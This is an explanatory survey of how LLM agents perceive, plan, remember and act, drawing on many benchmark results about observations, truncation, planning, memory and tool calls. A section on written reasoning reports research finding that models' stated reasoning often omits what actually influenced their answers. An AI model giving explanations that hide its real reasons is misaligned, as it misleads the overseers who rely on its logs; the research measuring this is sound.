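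Pass rates also depended on the type of component. In tasks that involved dragging, the average pass rate was 72.1% with the tree, 57.4% with the screenshot, 31.8% with marks and 29.7% with Browser-Use, whose DOM-based actions cannot reproduce a real drag. For advanced text and code editors, the order was almost reversed, with Browser-Use at 83.6% and the screenshot at 46.4%.

Some failures would have remained even with better perception. Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed runs from the three comparable settings. In 20.2%, the agent found the right slider or meter but couldn't set it to the right value, and in another 11.6% it never clicked a button such as "Apply" or "Save". In 11.2%, it acted on the wrong target.

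The benchmark tests only single components, not long tasks. Guan and colleagues also used the OpenAI models through a general chat interface instead of OpenAI's computer-use tools, so the results may understate what those models can do from screenshots. Stronger models have come out since, but on a harder set of 912 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.4% from screenshots alone, compared with 60.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.

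Stronger models also seem able to handle more text. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared page source with the accessibility tree on office software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the source, but weaker open models often did worse. The source helped models filter and sort lists, which is most of what the invoice task requires, but made them worse at filling in forms.

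Builders can also shorten the HTML source instead of replacing it. In *Beyond Pixels* (2025), an agent succeeded 73% of the time when the condensed version kept some of the HTML, and 42% of the time when it had no HTML structure at all. The nesting of elements apparently gives the agent information that their text alone does not.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compares structured and visual input on much longer tasks. Its 135 tasks take place in a simulated hospital records system, two simulated insurers' portals and a simulated fax system, and a task counts as done only if every part is right. With the same guidance on how the portals work, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.9% of the tasks when given the accessibility tree and 14.8% when given screenshots.

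That gap is larger than most in ComponentBench, but again the view was not the only thing that changed. The agent also had ready-made commands for downloading and uploading files when it used the tree, but only the mouse and keyboard when it used screenshots. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran in Anthropic's own computer-use software, still working from screenshots, it completed 36.3%, which closed more than half of the gap without structured input. The tree was also unusually good because it identified elements by clean labels that programmers add for testing. Bedi and colleagues note that real portals don't typically expose these labels.

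### When both the screenshot and the tree mislead

A dialog box can cause an agent to fail whether it works from screenshots or from the accessibility tree. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada et al., 2026) describes a flight booking site that opens with a privacy dialog in front of the booking form. An agent working from screenshots recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. An agent working from the accessibility tree had exact targets but kept trying to use the form, because the tree listed the dialog and the form side by side with no sign that one blocked the other.

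The first agent could identify the right target but not click it accurately, while the second clicked accurately but couldn't tell which elements were in front. Takeshita and colleagues found other faults in the trees that agents commonly receive. These trees include hidden elements, list the same visible item more than once, and give the position of an element's top left corner, which isn't always clickable.

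Their remedy is a set of rules that rewrites the tree before the model receives it. If new elements appear while the rest of the screen stays the same, the rules treat them as a dialog and list them separately. Other rules merge duplicates, shorten long paragraphs, replace corners with centre points and group elements into regions. Given the rewritten tree, the agent first tried to close the dialog, then worked out that it had to set some switches, and got past it.

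On 358 desktop tasks, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded 7.0% of the time with screenshots, 15.6% with the ordinary tree and 20.7% with the rewritten tree. The rewritten tree used about 22% as many tokens as the ordinary one. With only the dialog-detection rule switched on, the agent got past the dialog but often failed later, and overall success fell to 13.4%. The rewritten tree still lacks colours and icon shapes, because the original never contained them.

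These results might favor supplying both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, as *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a desktop computer, does in its main experiments. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses screenshots alone and tests numbered marks in a separate experiment. Its 300 tasks run on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and a screenshot is the only observation available on all of them. Accessibility trees vary between systems and applications, and some are incomplete or missing, so a comparison across platforms that relied on them would partly measure the quality of the trees.

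Twelve of the tasks involve both a desktop and a phone, whose screen appears in a window on the desktop. The desktop's tree would probably include that window but not the phone's buttons, whereas a screenshot shows them all.

Results varied by platform even though every agent received the same kind of picture. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. On Ubuntu, all three leading models beat the human rate of 74.6%, and Gemini 4 Argon reached 95.8%. On iOS, the best model scored 41.7%. Common errors included clicking a neighbouring control, misreading dense screens, forgetting copied information and failing to save the result. Changing the observation would not necessarily fix the last two.

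### Perception without a screen

An agent that repairs code or diagnoses a server may receive no images. Its observations are file contents, search results, log entries and error messages, and its perception module is the harness code that turns these into text and fits them into a size limit. The model receives only what the harness keeps. In Python, for example, an error report ends with the line that names the error, so a harness that keeps only the first 500 characters might include the list of function calls that led to the error but drop the error itself.

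Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this kind of loss in their own agent, which searches recordings of Linux system activity for the causes of faults. The harness truncated any tool result longer than a fixed length. Over 720 runs it truncated 3,827 of 11,189 results, about a third, even though the largest input filled less than 6% of the context window.

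The tool always printed its fields in the same order, so truncation kept removing the same ones. In the 742 calls with truncated results, the list of software that had started during the recording reached the model 99.3% of the time, and the list of software that was already running only 4.7%. Depending on the application and set-up, the agent identified 40 to 55 of 60 faults involving the first group of software and 0 to 24 of 60 involving the second.

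That match doesn't prove that the cut caused the errors, so Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then deliberately reintroduced the cut. On faults where the culprit had started during the recording, the agent identified it in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired harness and 15 of 15 with the cut, but the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. When they also reversed the order of the fields, so that the culprit vanished from the list, the agent still got every case right, using 76 calls. The culprit was so active that it still appeared near the top of other tables.

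The agent had no such second route to a less conspicuous culprit. In a recording from a larger system, it named the culprit in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in none of 5 with the cut. Sehgal and colleagues still regard the effect on accuracy as an open question, because there were few runs and half of the repaired ones also failed. But the experiment shows that counting correct answers can miss the damage, because an agent may make up for lost information with extra work.

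Other harnesses have this problem too. Of seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues examined, two have general-purpose code that cuts tool output by position. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three frameworks don't cut at all, so the model receives the full output.

How often observations are truncated depends on the limit. *TurnCost* (2026) found that coding agents with a limit of 100,000 characters had 0.92% of 56,164 observations truncated, though 367 of the 600 runs had at least one truncation. The notice that marks the truncation also matters. When it included advice, such as narrowing the search, the agent's next action did that in 76.9% of 468 cases, compared with 44.0% of only 50 cases after a bare notice. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a system that replaces the missing part of a long accessibility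 tree with the numbers of the removed elements, so the model can tell that something is missing and request it.

Summaries are riskier in this respect, because a fluent summary doesn't show what it leaves out. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared two ways of shrinking a coding agent's history, summarising it with a language model and blanking out old observations. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with blanking. The summaries probably obscured signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop sooner. With Qwen3-32B, one of the three models tested, blanking produced the longer runs.

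### Hard cases for the definition

A search query is an action, even though it only obtains information, because the model has to request that information. The same is true of the weather reports in the umbrella example. Only the conversion of the results into text is perception. Xi and colleagues make the same division and list search tools under action.

The line between perception and action depends on the representation, however, because perception is what the harness supplies unasked and action is what the model has to request. In HealthAdminBench, an agent with the accessibility tree receives the whole page at once, so it rarely gains anything by scrolling, while an agent with screenshots has to scroll to reach the lower half of the same page. In the invoice example, the first agent would receive the 11 rows below the edge of the window as part of its observation, and the second would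 need an action to see them. A builder could go further and have the harness fetch every page of the list before the model receives anything, which would make the whole list part of perception.

Zooming in on an image is another such action, which some models can take by requesting an enlarged crop while they reason about the image. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) replaced the requested crops with random ones. Accuracy fell sharply, partly because the models kept requesting new crops until they reached the limit without answering. When forced to answer at that point, two sizes of Qwen3-VL recovered much of the loss but stayed 17 to 18 percentage points below their normal accuracy, and Mini-o3 stayed 51 points below. The requested crops had therefore supplied information that the models needed.

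The image encoder inside a multimodal model is harder to classify. It divides a picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers that the language model can process. Xi and colleagues count it as perception, which fits its function. Whether it is a separate module depends on how the developers built the model. Some connect an existing encoder to an existing language model by training only a small layer between them, so the encoder remains a distinct, replaceable part. Others train the whole system together.

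The alternative is to have one model write a caption and pass it to another as text. Xi and colleagues warn that captions can lose a lot of information, but a person can read a caption and check it. If an encoder blurs the small grey text "1–25 of 31", the log doesn't show the error, because it contains only the original screenshot, where the text is legible.

An agent's own notes raise a different problem because they come from the model, not the environment. In HealthAdminBench, the model ends each reply with a line of key facts, which the harness copies into later inputs. This is memory, which belongs to the brain. But if an agent saves notes to a file and opens it later, the text arrives through perception, as the result of a tool call, even though the model wrote it. The source matters because rereading notes can only repeat a mistake the model made when writing them, whereas observing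 the environment again can correct it.

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running a chemistry simulator, which writes a long report. The agents could also have the simulator write selected values to a second file of their own design. When the harness pasted the report into the model's input, the agents used it. When the harness supplied only a table of contents and left the agents to open the report, three GPT models ignored the report in 42–60% of runs and usually used their own file instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored it far less often.

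Both files contained the right value, but the agents' own file gave more digits. In one question about acidity, the report gave the correct option, 2.751, and the agent's file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this value instead of rounding it, and chose 2.750. To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from the same point under both arrangements. Its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the table of contents. Instructing agents to round correctly did not help, but when they were instructed to answer from the report, those that had seen the correct value gave the right answer about 99% of the time.

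## The brain: planning and memory

After each observation, the brain recalls relevant information, reasons about the task, plans, and chooses one action. At step 3 of the invoice run, for example, the model infers from "1–25 of 31" that six rows remain, plans to read them before emailing anyone, and requests a click on "Next page".

The model reasons, plans and chooses actions in one stream of text, sometimes in a single sentence. Recall is split between the harness, which selects the earlier text that goes back into the input, and the model, which combines that text with knowledge stored in its parameters during training, such as that "1–25 of 31" is a page counter.

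### Four ways to plan

The invoice run used interleaved planning, as ReAct does. The model picks one step, receives the result and then picks the next. This suits an unfamiliar site because no step depends on guessing what an unseen page contains. But the model may plan only one step ahead. It could email finance the four invoices from the first page, then find the "Next page" button and send a second email with the other two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that every call to the model includes the whole history, which is expensive.

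The alternative is to plan first and then execute, as in the open-loop version of the invoice task, where the plan missed the second page. Such a plan would also break if the site used the word "Open" instead of "Unpaid". Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, describe the general weakness of a full plan, which is that the agent either fails or has to plan again when a page differs from the plan's assumptions. They knew of no established web agent that worked purely from a full plan, so they built one and compared it with a step-by-step agent on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. The step-by-step agent, which succeeded on 38.41% of tasks, stayed closer to the routes that people took. The full-plan agent did better on technical measures such as choosing the right page element, which it did 89% of the time.

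*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) includes a replanning prompt that asks the model to choose between starting over and continuing from the last successful action. If the invoice run failed after the email went out, starting over would send the list twice. To choose correctly, the agent therefore needs to know which actions it cannot undo.

Planning first makes more sense once the agent has a description of the site. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes a system that stores a map of an application and then writes the whole plan as a program in one call to the model. If part of the program fails, the system works step by step until it has fixed the problem. A monthly invoice check would suit this method.

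*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared writing a whole plan with choosing the next few steps after receiving earlier results. GPT-5 got 74.5% of whole plans and 77.4% of next steps right, while GPT-4o got 19.5% and 57.6%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a whole plan contains many decisions and a next-step question only one to three. A more informative test added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's score fell by 22.0 percentage points on whole plans but only 6.7 on next steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 12.3 and 0.9. Some weaker models' scores hardly changed on either task. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model writing a whole plan selects many tools without feedback, so each added tool gives it more chances to go wrong. Another model judged the plans, and no agent carried them out.

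Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, had agents carry out plans for 158 WebArena tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. They had a model write one plan from the user's request and a screenshot of the first page. Agents solved 45 of the tasks at least once, but that total pools more than 30 combinations of models and plan formats with five runs each, so every task got at least 180 attempts instead of 25. No single combination solved more than 10.7% of the tasks, and agents without a plan might also have solved some of them with more attempts.

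Zambrano and colleagues also tested agents that rewrote their plan at every step. When the same model planned and executed, these agents matched or beat agents with any of the fixed plans on the number of tasks solved at least once. But the agents with fixed plans usually repeated their successes more consistently. The agents that rewrote their plans often got stuck in loops or marked a subtask complete too early. All the models tested are well behind current ones.

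Hierarchical planning combines the two approaches. A higher level sets subgoals, such as "collect every unpaid invoice over €500" and "email the list to finance", and a lower level chooses the steps for each. If the invoice filter has an unexpected name, only the lower-level steps have to change. Hierarchical planning fails when the two levels have conflicting information about the current situation, such as whether the filter is already on.

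*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such disagreements by giving the two levels to separate agents. Each agent reported key facts about the current state in a fixed format so that software could compare the reports. In puzzles about pushing boxes and moving through rooms, the agents contradicted each other at least once in 85.0% of failed runs, although both had received the same observation. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handoffs when they worked from pictures and 9.6% when they worked from text. Supplying the true state raised the success rate of one pair of GPT-5.6 models from 47.2% to 84.1%, though part of that gain probably came from having correct information rather than from agreement.

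With search, the agent compares several possible plans. Shahnovsky and Dror describe a version in which a scoring function rates how close each state seems to the goal, from 0 to 1. The agent continues from the most promising state and keeps the others in reserve. On the billing site, it might rate "Invoices" at 0.7 and "Customers" at 0.4, open "Invoices" first, and go back to "Customers" if the invoice list had no filter. Like Reflexion, search works best where the agent can undo its actions. It also depends on accurate scores.

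In *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), 14 models planned chains of disaster-response tools, such as a rainfall forecast that feeds a flood model. No planning method was best for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference plan in 73.39% of 233 tasks with one search method and 72.53% with ordinary written reasoning, a difference of two tasks. GPT-5.4 gained more from a second search method, which raised its score from 62.23% to 65.67%. The smallest model, Ministral-3B, scored 3.86% with that method and 36.91% with interleaved planning, perhaps because a weak planner is also a weak judge of plans. *DisasterBench* compared the plans with a reference and didn't execute them, so interleaved planning got none of the real feedback that is its main advantage.

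### Getting a whole plan right

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests whether agents can make plans that satisfy many requirements at once. In one half, an agent looks up trains, hotels and opening hours and writes a trip schedule accurate to the minute, within a budget. In the other half, it fills a shopping cart at the lowest price, which may mean choosing a more expensive item because a coupon reduces the total. Code checks whether the trip is feasible in every respect and meets all of the user's wishes, and whether the cart contains exactly the right products.

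The leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page, last updated in March 2026, gives these percentages of fully correct plans, averaged over four runs:

| Model | Trips | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 35.0 | 61.4 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, reasoning off | 26.3 | 48.9 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 22.7 | 51.4 | 37.0 |
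| Qwen3.5-Plus, reasoning on | 25.0 | 46.7 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning off | 6.7 | 46.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 0.4 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In trip planning, GPT-5.2 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the separate requirements. It passed 88.5% of the eight groups of feasibility checks, compared with 86.1%, and met all of the user's wishes in 83.3% of trips, compared with 80.3%. But only 35% of its trips were fully correct, compared with 61.5% of Claude's. If errors fell at random, about 31% of GPT-5.2's trips (0.885^8 × 0.833) would be fully correct, close to the actual rate, but only 24% of Claude's would be. Claude's errors were concentrated in fewer trips than GPT-5.2's.

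The leaderboard doesn't include several stronger models that have come out since March, but other tests from 2026 show similar difficulties. In *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 92.35% of the individual checks but passed all of them on only 63.17% of tasks. *MA-Bench* (2026), published in October, grades written plans for responding to crises. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the grading points right, and every plan by the 16 models contained several wrong moves.

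### From prompted to trained reasoning

Between 2022 and 2024, developers mostly used prompts to get models to write out their reasoning. A typical ReAct harness gave the model worked examples and told it to label its text "Thought" and "Action". The harness then stopped generation before the model could make up an observation, and extracted the action from the text by pattern matching.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar model, R1, in January 2025 and described how it had rewarded the model for correct final answers. Later models, such as OpenAI's o3, learned to call tools in the middle of their reasoning.

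This made the worked examples, the labels and the pattern matching unnecessary, and often the separate planning call too. The harness now sends descriptions of the tools and receives structured requests. It must also send the model's earlier reasoning back with the tool result, since otherwise the model has to continue without it. Builders can see less of the reasoning than before, because some companies show only a summary.

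On DeepPlanning, reasoning seems to help some models much more than others. GPT-5.2 went from 6.8% to 48.2% with its reasoning turned up, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 11 percentage points, but Qwen3.5-Plus did slightly worse. Each comparison uses the same model with reasoning on and off, so it doesn't measure what the training itself contributed.

Explicit plans can still help models with trained reasoning. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) presents a harness for medical tasks whose parts can be switched off one at a time. One part lets the model write a plan and then shows it the plan on every turn. Without this part, GPT-OSS-120B gave up on browser tasks after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, and its success rate fell from 18% to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded as often as before in the browser, but on clinical calculation tasks its runs without a valid answer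 rose from 24 to 47 out of 96. The displayed plan apparently helped both models, which have trained reasoning, to keep going and finish.

### Is the written reasoning the plan or a report of it?

An agent's written reasoning might only accompany a decision the model would have made anyway, so reading the log may not reveal why the agent acted. ReAct alternates thoughts and actions, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that the thoughts explain the computation behind an action.

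Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), for example by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on some multiple-choice tests, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The reasoning seems to matter most when the model can't easily reach the answer without writing out intermediate results.

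An agent's later steps often depend on text it wrote earlier. In the invoice run, the email uses the four invoice numbers that the model wrote down at step 3. In the MedicalHarness experiment, removing the displayed plan changed how long the model worked, which also supports the view that written plans affect behavior. Written reasoning can make results worse, too. In DisasterBench, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason before planning lowered its score from 57.94% to 36.05%, so the reasoning did more than accompany the model's decisions. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning could interfere with the required output format.

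However, a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are old now, and the questions were short, so the result may not carry over to long agent runs. But agents can also ignore what they have written, like the ones that acknowledged evidence against a mistaken belief and carried on regardless.

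Both findings can hold for the same trace. The model may need the text to hold its intermediate results, while something it never mentions influences its choice. For example, an agent might leave one customer's invoice off the list and give a sensible, accurate explanation that isn't the reason it left the invoice off. A log is therefore better evidence of which facts an agent worked with than of why it chose one option over another.

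### Short-term and long-term memory

An agent's short-term memory is the text in its context window. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step has 200,000 tokens of history after 100 steps. Because the harness resends the history with every call, the model will have processed about 10 million tokens by then. Harnesses can shorten the history in several ways, and each loses different information in the invoice task.

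Truncation removes the oldest text, so in the invoice run the agent could lose the first four invoices. A well-designed harness at least keeps the user's request, which would otherwise be removed first.

Another method is to blank out old tool results and keep the model's own thoughts and actions. The agent can still write the email from its notes, but if the user then also wants the customers' names, the agent has to open the page again.

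A summary of the older steps, such as "found four unpaid invoices over €500 on the first page", can be correct but useless for writing the email. Wang, Zhao and Ding suggest keeping a separate record of key facts with their dates and sources, so the agent can return to the original.

Long-term memory is information stored outside the context window, such as a file or a database, which the harness or the model has to fetch. It can last for months, so the agent needs a way to pick out the few entries that matter. A well-known method comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues at Stanford simulated a small town of 25 characters. Each stored memory gets three scores, which the software scales to between 0 and 1 and adds up:

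```
score = recency + importance + relevance
```

The recency score falls by 0.5% for every hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. A language model rates the memory's importance from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a breakup). Relevance measures how similar in meaning the memory is to the current situation, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts.

Suppose the invoice agent has a memory from three weeks ago that finance wants lists as a spreadsheet, and one from an hour ago that a page loaded slowly. With invented values, the first scores 0.08 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.78 and the second 1.00 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.50, so the agent retrieves the useful one first. If the builder counted recency double, the totals would be 1.86 and 2.50, and the order would reverse. None of the three scores measures whether a memory is still true, so the agent will retrieve the old instruction even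 if finance has since changed its mind.

### What happens without summaries

Wang, Zhao and Ding measured the effect of summaries by turning them off in several existing harnesses. In each task, the agent had to find one fact, such as a dose or a lab result, in the records of 70 to 100 medical consultations. The table shows the share of runs that gave the right answer and how many exceeded the context window.

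| Harness | Model | Window (tokens) | With summaries | Without | Runs that overflowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Agents | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80,000 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0 → 10 of 69 |
| Deep Agents | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64,000 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0 → 15 of 69 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80,000 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 8 → 25 of 69 |
| Deep Agents | GPT-OSS-120B | 80,000 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 → 4 of 69 |
| Hermes | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80,000 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 → 0 of 23 |

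The fall from 0.52 to 0.38 amounts to about ten runs, and ten more runs overflowed. In every row, there were no more lost successes than additional overflows. The summaries may therefore have helped mainly by preventing runs from ending early, since Deep Agents and OpenClaw end a run when the text no longer fits. Hermes trims the history and continues, and turning off its summaries made no difference.

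Summaries also mattered little when the text rarely reached the limit. With the models' full windows of 131,072 or 262,144 tokens, the harnesses summarised in only 2–5% of runs. GPT-OSS-120B seldom filled even the smaller window. In the researchers' own harness, which had a limit of 65,536 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never overflowed on the clinical calculations, and its score was about the same with or without summaries. On browser tasks, where the history grows much faster, 67 of its 72 runs overflowed without summaries, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%.

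### Does memory belong to the brain?

Xi and colleagues' scheme puts memory in the brain, while some later surveys make it a separate part. The argument for keeping it in the brain is that a model can't plan without memory and using memory well is partly a skill of the model. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that plan tasks on phones, scores this skill separately. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on tool use (77.60%) but scored 71.81% on memory use, behind Claude Fable 5 (76.33%).

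The argument against this is that builders can change an agent's memory without changing the model. On the medical record questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored between 0.36 and 0.80 depending on which of five harnesses it ran in. Some of that gap arose because runs in some harnesses ended without an answer, but on the questions the model answered in all five, its scores still ranged from 0.56 to 0.85. The harnesses differed in more than memory, so these figures don't isolate the effect of memory.

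The most workable boundary for the brain is the context window. Text in the window belongs to the brain because the model's decision depends on it directly. A database of old notes is outside the brain, and its contents reach the model the same way as information from any other source.

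## Action: from a decision to an executed operation

At step 4 of the invoice run, the model decides to email six invoices to finance, but it produces only text. The action module is the part of the harness that turns this text into an operation, here by passing a message to a mail server. Most agents do this through tool calls, structured requests that the model writes and ordinary software executes.

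### One tool call, step by step

Before the task begins, the harness puts a description of every tool into the model's input. For the email tool, it might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":      {"type": "string", "description": "Full email address"},
      "subject": {"type": "string"},
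      "body":    {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The schema lists the parameters, their types and which of them the model must fill in. To send the list, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each parameter:

```
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "finance@example.com",
    "subject": "Unpaid invoices over €500",
    "body": "INV-20417, Marlow Print, €1,240.00 ..."
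  }
}
```

The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. Then it runs the corresponding function and adds the result, such as "accepted for delivery", to the model's next input. This result is the feedback E from the loop.

Suppose the model had written this instead:

```
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {"recipient": "finance", "body": "INV-20417 ..."}
}
```

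The schema has no "recipient" field, and the call lacks two required fields. The harness sends no email and returns an error such as "Missing required fields: to, subject". The model can correct the call at the next step, so the mistake wastes one step.

This works only if the error reaches the model. Errors often failed to reach it, which led to a change in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools. When users gave a flight date without a year, the code editor Cursor typically filled in 2024. The booking tool rejected the date, but the application caught the error and didn't pass it on, and the model repeated the same request three times. The standard now requires servers to report rejected arguments in a result the model can read.

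A schema can require a correctly formatted date but not a future one, so the tool's own code has to check that the date is in the future. Some mistakes pass every check. If the model puts a customer's address in the "to" field by mistake, the call is still well formed and the mail server accepts it. Sample calls in the tool description can help the model choose values. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that they raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90% in internal tests.

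### Tools, code, clicks and movement

Arunkumar and colleagues compare the advantages and limitations of the main forms of action. The table below uses similar categories but splits screen control by how the model identifies its target.

| Form | Reach | Precision | Cost per step | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool call | Only the operations a builder has provided | Exact | One model call, plus the tool descriptions in the input | Wrong tool or wrong value |
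| Code | Whatever the program has access to | Exact, including its mistakes | One model call for many operations, plus a secure place to run them | A crash partway through, or a wrong rule applied to every item |
| Click by element number | Interfaces that list their elements | Reliable if the list is correct | About one model call per click, often with a long list in the input | Missing or outdated element |
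| Click by coordinates | Anything on the screen | Depends on how accurately the model points | About one model call per click, with a screenshot | Clicking a neighbouring control |
| Physical movement | Objects near the robot | Limited by sensors and motors | Model calls plus the time the movement takes | Missed grasp or dropped object |

On a billing site that offers no tools, the agent has to use the screen. Even when it has both options, it may rarely use the tool. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), even a reasoning model called a tool on fewer than one task in five, and on fewer than one in four of the tasks where a tool was available. Screenshots accounted for most of the tokens used in that study. Keeping the last two screenshots instead of the last four cut total input by about a third but lowered accuracy.

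### Code in place of separate calls

If the billing site had a tool for listing invoices, the model could write a program that calls it:

```
found = []
page = 1
while True:
    result = list_invoices(status="unpaid", page=page)
    found += [r for r in result["rows"] if r["amount"] > 500]
    if page == result["pages"]:
        break
    page += 1
print(found)
```

This replaces the first three steps of the run, and the 25 smaller invoices never enter the context window. However, the model receives nothing until the program prints, so the loop is open until then. The program would drop an invoice for £480, even though it is worth more than €500, and the model would have no chance to notice.

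*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared several such interfaces on simulated office work. On 174 tasks in a software company, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with a catalogue of 60 tools and 69.4% with only a command line, where it could run any code. With the command line, the cost per task fell from $1.20 to $0.37. GPT-5.5 improved by a similar amount. On 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, the gain was only 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers had to build the software company's tool catalogue themselves, so the catalogue's quality may explain part of the larger gain there. Agents given both the catalogue and the command line did not do detectably better than agents with only the command line.

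Mak and colleagues also tested programs that could only call tools from the catalogue. These used fewer tokens than separate calls but scored about the same in most comparisons. In the software company, only 65.2% of the programs reported success, against 93.3% of separate calls, perhaps because a program that makes several calls can fail at any of them. The researchers recommend the command line where builders can isolate it, and restricted programs where security rules require a fixed catalogue.

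Whether code helps also depends on the model. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that code was at least as accurate as structured calls for 11 of 14 models, but average accuracy across all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0% against 78.6%). Three OpenAI models, the latest of them GPT-5.4 mini, wrote a backslash and an "n" where a line break belonged, so their longer scripts crashed. The tools in this test only returned the arguments they were given, so the test measured whether the calls were correct, not how well agents used the results.

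Code had a clear advantage when a task needed very many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote out up to 70 separate calls without omissions, but it produced a complete set only 75% of the time at 72 calls and never at 100. With code, it covered all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 with either method.

### Moving a robot

A language model is too slow to steer a robot arm moment by moment. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra instead gave commands such as "move to this position" or "close the gripper". Some commands started a smaller trained model that turns camera images directly into movement. This resembles the layered robots of the 1990s, in which a slow planner directed fast controllers.

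On 700 simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 63.1% of the time when the model issued these commands as separate tool calls, and 71.7% when the model wrote short programs that combined the commands, checked the outcome and retried. On the tasks both versions solved, using programs reduced the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74. Each call cost about 10 cents with tools and 9 cents with programs, so most of the saving came from making fewer calls.

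In one task, both versions dropped a moka pot. The version that wrote programs worked out the pot's tilt from the surface of its lid, turned it upright and set it on the burner. The other version failed. On a separate benchmark, GPT-6 Astra did 2.3 times as well with a small library of geometric commands as when it controlled the gripper directly. Changing the action module can therefore greatly affect performance even when the brain stays the same, though all of these results come from simulation.

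### The Model Context Protocol

Without a shared format, connecting ten agents to twenty services could take 200 separate integrations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, reduces this to thirty. Each of the twenty services gets a server, which is a program that offers its tools in a standard form, and each of the ten agents gets a client that can connect to any server.

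According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the client asks the server for its list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas, which the harness passes to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result. The protocol's blog post announcing the July 2026 version reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software libraries, though many of these are probably automated.

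That version no longer keeps a session open between calls. A server that manages a shopping cart therefore returns an identifier for the cart, and the model has to include it in every later call. If the harness summarises the history and drops the identifier, the agent loses access to the cart.

### Too many tools

MCP makes it easy to connect tools, but their descriptions take up space in the context window. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the schemas for PayPal's more than 2,000 tools would take up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token window, before the user's first request.

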